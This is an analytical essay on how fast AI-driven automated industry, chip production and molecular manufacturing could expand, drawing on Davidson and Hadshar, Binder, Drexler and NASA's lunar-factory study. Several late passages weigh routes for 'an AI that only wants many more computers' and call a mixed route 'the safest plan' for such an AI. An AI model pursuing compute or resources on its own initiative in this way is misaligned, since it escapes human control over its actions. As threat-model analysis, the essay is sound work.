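AI can quickly get more out of existing plants. The clearest opportunity is to improve yield, the share of finished chips that work. If faults land at random, a chip of area A has a chance of about e^(−AD) of being fault-free, where D is the number of faults per unit area. With 0.1 faults per square centimetre, a large AI processor of eight square centimetres would have a 45 per cent chance. Halving the number of faults raises that to 67 per cent, so the same wafers give about 50 per cent more good chips. Eliminating faults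 would give 2.2 times the original number, the most that better yield could contribute in this example. Real processors gain less because they have spare circuits that make up for some faults.

Better scheduling could also shorten the six months a wafer may spend in production, much of which is waiting. In a simple model of a queue, the average time a wafer spends at a machine is t/(1 − u), where t is the processing time and u is the share of the day the machine is busy. At a machine that is busy 90 per cent of the time, a wafer therefore spends on average ten times as long as its processing takes. An AI could reduce the waiting by predicting breakdowns and smoothing the flow of wafers. Cutting six months to three would deliver a plant's first chips sooner and let engineers developing a new process find out sooner whether a change has worked, but it wouldn't double the number of wafers the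 plant makes each month.

Design may have the most room for improvement, because an AI could find circuits that do more computing per wafer without requiring new machines, though the new chips would still take months to make. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the AI company Mistral in 2025 and plans to explore using Mistral's models in its products, research and operations. The difference in construction times between Arizona and Taiwan suggests that better planning could also halve them in some places.

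New kinds of machine are harder to develop quickly. In ASML's *Making EUV*, one of the company's engineers recalls that work on EUV began in 1997. The first machine reached a customer in 2010, with a light source of only one watt, and chipmakers needed nine more years to bring products to market. Much of that time went into making the machines productive enough and learning how to use them. AI could shorten this work by choosing better experiments, but engineers had to run each improved light source in a real machine to find its faults.

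Machines that people already know how to make would also still take time to build and install. ASML is trying to cut assembly of an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. With the shorter assembly time, four to six months for installation and up to six for the first wafers, the total could reach 16 months, even if the mirrors and the building are ready on the first day. If Zeiss needs another building for the mirrors, the wait could be several years.

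## Automated industry that builds more of itself

EUV machines are slow to make partly because few people have the skills that ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers need. Robots that could do all of those jobs would end that shortage, and they could also build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how robot factories might then build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and they call their paper a rough research note. In their account, industry grows with ordinary machinery for a long time before molecular machines appear.

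### From directed workers to robot factories

The industrial explosion begins with AI systems directing human workers rather than robots. The AI takes over design and management, and people do the physical work, perhaps wearing cameras so that the AI can advise them on each task. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that this makes workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. They also expect twice as many manual workers, because AI will have taken the office jobs. Multiplying these gains and rounding down gives a tenfold rise in physical output, which the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* predicts "within a few years".

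Tenfold looks too high. Making ten times as many cars takes roughly ten times as much steel. Good advice can't get much more from a furnace already running at full capacity. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), implies a much smaller gain from better management. A US plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

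Robots then gradually replace the manual workers. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Once the network needs no people, the size of the human workforce no longer limits its growth. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a fully automated system could double in about a year with today's physical technology.

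In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it uses. Running factories day and night under better management would shorten that time.

The paper's other method starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and fast growth requires new factories. Including that cost raises the estimate back to one to two years, which cheap AI labour might then reduce to one year. The paper's appendix concludes with "on the order of a few years", which is a safer reading of such rough evidence.

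### What one robot has to reproduce

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

Output of humanoid robots is small but rising fast. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives the total for 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates for the first half of 2026, 19,100 and just over 22,000. It also reports a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a still higher Chinese count. Morgan Stanley now expects China to ship 50,000 this year, according to *China humanoid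 robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). These organisations can't all be counting the same thing. But the estimate of just over 22,000 is nearly four times the same firm's figure for a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every six months.

None of these robots can do everything a human worker does. If a $30,000 robot could, and it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year, so by Binder's calculation it would pay for itself in six weeks.

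That would be enough to make another robot only if production took just labour, but it also takes machine tools, steel mills, mines, refineries and power plants. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts about $34 trillion of such capital in the United States, including roads and water systems. The US economy produced roughly $20 trillion in 2017, the year of Binder's production data, so each dollar of yearly output needs about $1.70 of capital. Labour earns a little under 60 per cent of that output. A robot doing $260,000 of work would therefore contribute to about $450,000 of output and need about $765,000 of other capital.

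| What has to double | Cost per robot | Output per year | Time to pay back | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot alone | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The robot and its share of factories, mines, refineries and power plants | $795,000 | $450,000 | 21 months | 15 months |

The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because each new machine starts producing before the rest are finished. With continuous reinvestment, it is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the payback time.

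The robot makes up less than 4 per cent of the larger sum. If it were free, the doubling time would shorten by less than three weeks, so a fall in the price of robots is weak evidence of how fast industry could grow.

### Copying the whole supply chain

This sketch ignores wear and tear and assumes the economy keeps its present mix of industries. Binder's calculation accounts for wear and tear and lets the mix change. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. He combines the tables for 398 industries with data on their equipment, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all of them could grow together. The fastest-growing economy would devote more than a third of its output to construction and machinery, compared with about 6 per cent today.

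Binder gives growth rates, and dividing 0.69 by each rate gives the doubling time. Each row of the table adds one constraint to those above it.

| Constraint added | Doubling time at present working hours | Doubling time running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace the labour | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
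| Building and installation take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume some of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These times apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in two.

Industry could grow faster if factories were designed for robots. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this by removing offices and other things that only human workers need, replacing durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner, and bringing back some old production methods. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery, which is an advantage if labour costs almost nothing. Binder's central estimate is that such an economy would double in four to eight months, though he regards several of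 the adjustments as uncertain.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Standard theory partly supports him. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that doubling both capital and labour should double output, and that robots would make it possible to manufacture the labour. So the dispute is mostly about whether and when machines will take over every necessary job. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it commented that Binder's work shows that faster growth is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood".

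An engineer could object that averages hide products that are slow to make. Binder assumes that another dollar of output always takes the same inputs. But no American company builds complete EUV machines, so the US tables don't list the inputs for one. Extra steel mills also can't make up for a lack of the mirrors these machines need.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself, so the designers had to list everything a factory needs. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design. A 100-tonne "seed" would land and take a year to unpack. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. Other machines would cast parts, finish them with lasers and assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply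 1.7 megawatts. Each year the factory would make another 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a complete copy.

The team assumed a one-year replication time, then estimated that achieving it would take 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery and 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The study therefore shows that engineers found replication within a year believable, but it only weakly supports the similar figures that Davidson, Hadshar and Binder reached from economic data.

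Its treatment of closure, which is whether the factory could supply all of its own materials, energy and control, is more useful. For each part, the team also asked whether the factory could make enough of it, and fast enough. Earlier studies had found that space factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent were "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. One such study, on the website of the National Space Society, describes a plant that would make 100,000 tonnes of satellite parts a year, mostly from lunar material, but would still need thousands of tonnes a year from Earth.

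The 1980 team aimed to make everything on the Moon, even the chips. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their design met this goal by avoiding the need for many rare elements, and it allowed seven tonnes for the chip plant. That estimate doesn't apply to modern processors, since a single EUV machine weighs more than the entire lunar seed.

The team also calculated that the factory would have to process 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach 90 per cent closure. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory restricted to 18 elements. A factory that used the 84 elements found in US industry would need 2,984 kilograms, hundreds of times as much as for 90 per cent closure.

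### How a missing 4 per cent sets the growth rate

Suppose a system makes a share c of its own mass and buys the rest. If it can buy V tonnes of parts, it can build at most

V ÷ (1 − c) tonnes of machinery.

Each tonne of bought parts allows ten tonnes of machinery at 90 per cent closure and 25 tonnes at 96 per cent. Better closure therefore permits a larger system, but the supply of bought parts still limits its growth. For example, robots that could double in number every year might depend on chips whose supply grows by 30 per cent a year, the rate at which ASML plans to expand its output of EUV machines. Once any spare chips had run out, the number of robots would grow 14-fold in ten years instead of a thousandfold.

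Binder draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. If people still had to do one task in 20, he writes, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the last tasks. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so at Binder's rates there would be roughly five years to automate them. That seems reasonable for bearings, which many companies already know how to make, but more doubtful for the most advanced chips. Older chips can run a robot's motors, but an AI trying to build more computers would need the advanced ones, which are the hardest product for automated industry to make for itself.

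*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes this gradual approach, starting with machines that can make only some of their own parts and working up to an industry that can make all of them. The plan would require landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The industry would end up with 156 tonnes of machinery in one scenario and as much as 40,000 tonnes in another, so the forecast depends heavily on its assumptions.

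### Aircraft, solar panels and power stations

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. China made about 125 gigawatts of solar panels in 2020 and about 500 in 2023. In both cases people built and equipped factories about as fast as Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to. They cite similar growth in solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have all doubled about every two years.

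But each of these industries drew on a much larger economy. The aircraft industry took over car factories and hired workers from other jobs. The solar companies could buy glass, aluminium and electricity from suppliers that were already huge. Growth is much slower when the suppliers have to grow too.

| What grew | Period | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft built per year | 1940–44 | 1 year |
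| Chinese solar panels made per year | 2020–23 | 18 months |
| The whole US economy | 1940–44 | 5 years |
| Chinese electricity generation | 2000–10 | 6 years |

The Chinese power boom is the best comparison with an automated economy, because China had plenty of workers moving from farms to cities and invested around 40 per cent of its output. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months, more than three times as fast. Part of the difference is because much of China's investment went into housing and its factories had to train their workers. But no large economy has come near Binder's rate, and the surges in single products don't show that one could.

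### Energy, permits and ore

Binder finds that energy constraints would slow growth but not stop it. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. If solar panels and batteries supplied all the power, the doubling time of a system running day and night would rise from about 11 months to 18, before allowing for construction delays or consumption.

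Permits could matter more. *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (Bazilian and Owens, 2026) points out that a data-centre developer who gets a federal site still has to go through environmental review, buy power, connect to the grid and build. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* puts the median wait to join the US grid at nearly five years. Stonepeak is an investment firm arguing for faster permits, but long queues are a real problem.

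The effect of such waits follows from a short equation. If a system would grow at a rate a when new equipment worked at once, but all of it has to wait L years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year gives a doubling time of 11 months without delays. A one-year wait for everything raises this to 17 months, and a five-year wait raises it to almost three years. With a five-year wait, even doubling the machinery's productivity would cut the doubling time only to about 26 months. AI could prepare the applications faster, but governments would also have to decide on them faster. Binder expects construction to move to whichever state or country allows it. That is plausible for steel mills and data centres, but less so for equipment that only one company in the world can make.

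Poorer ore looks unlikely to slow the first three doublings much, but it could become a problem soon afterwards. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that it would contain about 0.15 per cent in an economy ten times as large, which is slightly more than three doublings. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Thicker aluminium wires could replace most copper ones. Mining is also such a small part of the economy that a tenfold rise in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would reduce the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another version of Binder's first part, objected that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the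 entire economy. That would matter for electronics, though manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose.

### Nanotechnology as the last stage

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost halves after every three doublings, as it has across the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before. After 30 doublings, the next would take about nine hours. But at that rate an infinite number of doublings would take less than five years (1 + 0.79 + 0.63 and so on), so the trend has to break at some point. It takes time for concrete to set, for furnace linings to cure, and for engineers to raise a new chip plant's yield. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories and infrastructure may not get cheaper as quickly as robots do.

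In their account, nanotechnology comes in when ordinary machines can't be built any faster. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, and an engineer commenting on Binder's series estimated how much this would help a machine shop that makes its own tools. A full-sized shop would take about a year to double, while one a fifth of the size, running continuously with cheaper equipment, would take about five weeks. Some processes, including heating, don't speed up when machines are smaller.

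Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on speed on fruit flies, a comparison that Epoch AI considers weak evidence, and on rats, which can double in number in about six weeks. They suggest that machines could double in days or weeks. They cite *Nanosystems* for the machines themselves, so this last stage depends on the same untested reactions as Drexler's design and on the same first factory, which does not yet exist. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, renames the stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

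The order of the stages isn't fixed. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before robot factories exist. They also point out that some research can't speed up until industry has built more equipment for experiments. Mechanosynthesis is an example, since robots could build thousands of microscopes for it, and only a handful exist now.

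## The routes compared, from first machine to planetary scale

An industry that doubles every year would take about 3,000 times as long to double as Drexler calculated for a nanofactory. But it would start with all existing machinery, and it wouldn't depend on chemistry that nobody has made work. The table compares these two routes with the others.

| Route | Demonstrated so far | Missing before it can expand itself | Doubling time once running | Feedstock | Does it make computers? |
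|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed nanofactory | Placing carbon pairs on silicon, up to four in sequence | Reliable reactions on diamond, moving parts, a full set of machines that can copy itself | 10,000 seconds (calculated) | Purified small molecules | Yes, by design |
| Free-living replicator | Nothing beyond natural algae and bacteria | Everything a nanofactory lacks, plus equipment for living outdoors | 100 seconds to several hours (calculated) | Air, sunlight, living matter | Only with extra machinery |
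| Bacteria | Complete self-copying | Nothing | 20 minutes to several hours | Sugar, salts, oxygen | No |
| Protein and DNA machines | Designed proteins, a simple DNA printer | A machine that builds stiff solids | Unknown | Amino acids and DNA | Only in later generations |
| Chip industry | Mass production of processors | Automated workers and suppliers | About 3.3 years (EUV machines in use) | Quartz, metals, many chemicals | Yes |
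| Automated industry | Robots that do some factory jobs | Robots that can do every job, including making chip machinery | About one to three years (estimated) | Ores, quartz, fuel or sunlight | Yes, but chips are its hardest product |

Bacteria already copy themselves within an hour, and the chip industry already makes computers, but no route yet does both.

### From one kilogram to the mass of the Earth

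The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. By the growth formula, a one-kilogram machine that kept doubling would reach that mass after

log₂(6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 82 doublings.

That would take 9.5 days at 10,000 seconds per doubling, and 82 years at one doubling a year. But automated industry would start with much more machinery. If the world has about a billion tonnes (10¹² kilograms) of useful machinery, which is only a round figure, industry would need 42 doublings, or 42 years. The same head start would save a nanofactory less than five days.

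These times exclude development. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first nanofactory takes ten years to develop and that robots able to do every industrial job take five. The table gives the total time under these assumptions, then with one assumption changed at a time.

| | Nanofactory grows to the Earth's mass | Industry grows to the Earth's mass | Industry grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
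| Starting assumptions | 10 years | 47 years | 12 years |
| Development takes half as long | 5 years | 45 years | 9 years |
| Each doubling takes twice as long | 10 years | 90 years | 18 years |
| The target is a tenth as large | 10 years | 44 years | 8 years |

How long the nanofactory route takes depends almost entirely on development time. Growth would take as long as the ten years of development only if the doubling time were about six weeks, 380 times what Drexler calculated. For an industry growing to the mass of the Earth, the doubling time matters far more than anything else.

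The last column is more relevant to an AI that only wants many more computers. A nanofactory that took 40 years to develop would still be the first to convert the whole planet, but it would have to be ready within about 12 years to reach a hundredfold expansion before ordinary machinery.

All these times are lower bounds because they account only for growth. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C once energy use reached about 22,000 times today's level, which is 14 doublings away. At the heat output Drexler calculated, nanofactories could reach the same limit in less than six days, when they made up less than a ten-billionth of the planet. Freitas found the same kind of limit for free-living replicators.

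Growth would have more room in space. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a self-copying factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or the asteroids. Shubov counts about 50 doublings to reach 10¹⁹ tons of structures and machinery, which implies a starting mass of roughly 9,000 tons. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the Sun's entire output would allow today's energy use to double 44 times.

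### Why most rock can't become diamond

A planet-sized supply of matter is useful only if it contains the right elements. The table lists the Earth's main elements, and carbon, as percentages by mass. The crustal figures follow *SCoRE* (2026), a study of rocky planets around other stars. The whole-Earth figures come from *The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet* (Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland, 2017).

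| Element | Continental crust | Whole Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| Silicon | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Aluminium | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Iron | about 4 | 31.2 |
| Magnesium | 2.2 | 15.1 |
| Carbon | 0.2 | about 0.26 |

The proportion of carbon in the whole Earth is very uncertain. *Carbon Depletion in the Early Solar System* (2023) gives an estimate of 0.04 to 0.07 per cent and an upper bound of about 0.4 per cent. Based on Wang and colleagues' numbers, 97 per cent of the carbon is in the iron core, under 2,900 kilometres of rock.

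According to Freitas, published designs for diamondoid machine parts are 20 to 58 per cent carbon by weight. Even if miners could extract all the carbon in the core, there would be enough to turn only about 1.3 per cent of the planet into machines of the least carbon-rich design.

A shortage of carbon rules out a planet made of diamond machines, but it would hardly restrict anyone who wanted billions of tonnes of diamond computers. Freitas's figures for the air, the oceans, living things, fossil fuels and undersea methane add up to about 70 trillion tonnes of carbon. A one-kilogram nanofactory would have to double 56 times to use it all, and heat would stop the doubling well before then.

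*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a forum post, points out that a planet's composition also varies from place to place. A machine designed for average rock might land on a plain of nearly pure silica, with the metals it needs many kilometres away. Shipping them in would take roads, vehicles and large processing plants, and the post questions why the machines would then need to be nanoscale. One reader replied that a machine could carry designs for many environments, since storing them takes little space. That is true, but somebody would first have to invent each design and test the reactions it depends on.

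### What it would take to build with silicates

Most rock consists of silicates, minerals in which silicon is bonded to oxygen, usually along with metals such as magnesium, iron and aluminium. Machines could build with silicates directly or remove the oxygen first.

Sapphire (aluminium oxide) is probably the best-known candidate for building directly. It is a little over a third as stiff as diamond. If a diamond arm had a stiffness of 10 N/m, heat would push its tip to a wrong site about six times in a billion. By the same calculation, a sapphire arm of the same shape would go wrong about once in a thousand times. A thicker arm could make up for this, but it would use more material and move more slowly.

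The chemistry would be a bigger problem. A machine would need tools for placing silicon, oxygen and several metals, and a way to cap half-built surfaces so that they didn't rearrange. Atoms in these oxides carry partial electric charges, so they attract one another over longer distances than atoms in diamond do, and their bonds are less directional, which makes it harder to confine a reaction to one site. Freitas and Merkle's nine tools handle only carbon, hydrogen and germanium. The Ottawa experiments include silicon, but none of their published reactions builds with oxygen.

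Even a machine made mostly of oxides would need some silicon or metal without the oxygen, because silica and sapphire are insulators and a computer needs parts that conduct. The simplest case is to split silica:

SiO₂ → Si + O₂

NIST's *Silicon Oxide, Cristobalite, Low (SiO2)*, a table of chemical data, shows that this takes at least 854.5 kilojoules of work per mole at room temperature. A mole of silicon weighs 28.1 grams, so the minimum is

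854.5 kJ ÷ 0.0281 kg ≈ 30.4 MJ per kilogram,

or about 8.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh). This is close to the 33 megajoules it takes to free a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide. A hotter process can take part of the energy as heat instead of electricity, but it doesn't need less in total.

Better technology can't save much on this step. *Techno-Economic Comparison of Molten-Salt Electrolysis and Carbothermic Reduction* (2026) reports that today's furnaces use 11 to 13 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon, as well as carbon. Purification offers much larger savings. *Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production* (Hoover, Bell and Rippy, 2024) puts the energy for making chip-grade silicon at up to 100 kWh per kilogram. In principle, removing the last few foreign atoms takes very little energy, so machines that sorted individual molecules might avoid most of that energy use.

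The furnaces also depend on carbon, which is scarce in the crust. Their overall reaction needs at least 0.86 kilograms of carbon per kilogram of silicon, more than a hundred times the ratio in the crust. An industry that spread through ordinary rock would have to recycle its carbon or stop using it.

Hoover and colleagues review the alternatives. Hydrogen doesn't reduce silica directly at normal pressure below about 2,400 °C. Aluminium and magnesium do, but they first have to be extracted from their own oxides. Electrolysis, which uses an electric current to remove the oxygen, needs no carbon if the electrodes contain none. The techno-economic study assumes that a molten-salt version would use 9 kWh per kilogram, very near the minimum, but estimates that the plant would cost two to nearly four times as much to build as a furnace with the same output. That would slow the growth of an industry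 that has to build its own plants.

Researchers who want to build on the Moon have tried similar methods on imitation lunar soil. According to *FarView* (2024), a proposal for a lunar radio telescope, laboratory experiments have extracted aluminium, silicon, iron and oxygen by passing a current through molten soil at more than 1,600 °C. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) describes a molten-salt method that works at about 950 °C and could recover 96 per cent of the oxygen. Common rock can therefore supply useful elements without any carbon, although neither method has run on an industrial scale.

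The energy required would still rule out refining the whole planet quickly. At 30.4 megajoules per kilogram, freeing all the Earth's silicon would take about 3 × 10³¹ joules, more than the Earth receives from the Sun in five million years. By Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate, fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would yield about half the energy needed.

### Mixed routes

An AI could pursue more than one route at once, expanding robots and chip plants while researchers developed molecular methods. Ten years of yearly doubling would give industry about a thousand times as much equipment. Some of it could be microscopes and laboratories, which would speed up the research as long as most experiments could run side by side. Industry could also supply the first nanofactory with purified molecules, electricity and cooling. This looks like the safest plan for an AI trying to get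 more computation, because it would keep getting more chips even if molecular manufacturing never worked.

A reader of *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* suggested the reverse order, in which molecular machines multiply first and then build larger machines to do most of the work. The larger machines wouldn't need to copy themselves. This approach suits rock well because refining rock takes great heat, which small furnaces can't hold. A furnace one micrometre wide has a million times as much surface for its volume as one a metre wide, so it would cool almost immediately.

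A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's forum post proposed breeding small, fast-growing organisms, then merging them into large "biorobots" that would build factories. Nobody knows how to make such creatures, and they would help little, since robots account for less than 4 per cent of the machinery that an automated economy has to reproduce.

It might be most useful to make only the chips by molecular methods and everything else by ordinary industry, because chips weigh very little. The silicon in a large AI processor weighs about 1.5 grams, so today's stock of roughly 20 million processors contains about 30 tonnes, not counting memory. One tonne of nanofactories working at Drexler's speed could make that mass of chips in three and a half days. Growing one kilogram of nanofactories to a tonne would take only ten doublings, and existing chemical plants could supply the feedstock.

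This would also remove the need for EUV machines, which may be the hardest equipment for automated industry to copy. In the earlier example, the slow-growing chip supply limited the number of robots to 14-fold growth in ten years. If molecular methods removed that limit after five years, the number of robots would grow about 120-fold.

Power stations would then become the main constraint. In ordinary circuits, the molecular transistor that Merkle and colleagues designed would release about as much energy per switching operation as present-day electronics, so doubling the computing would take about twice the electricity unless the new chips used reversible circuits.
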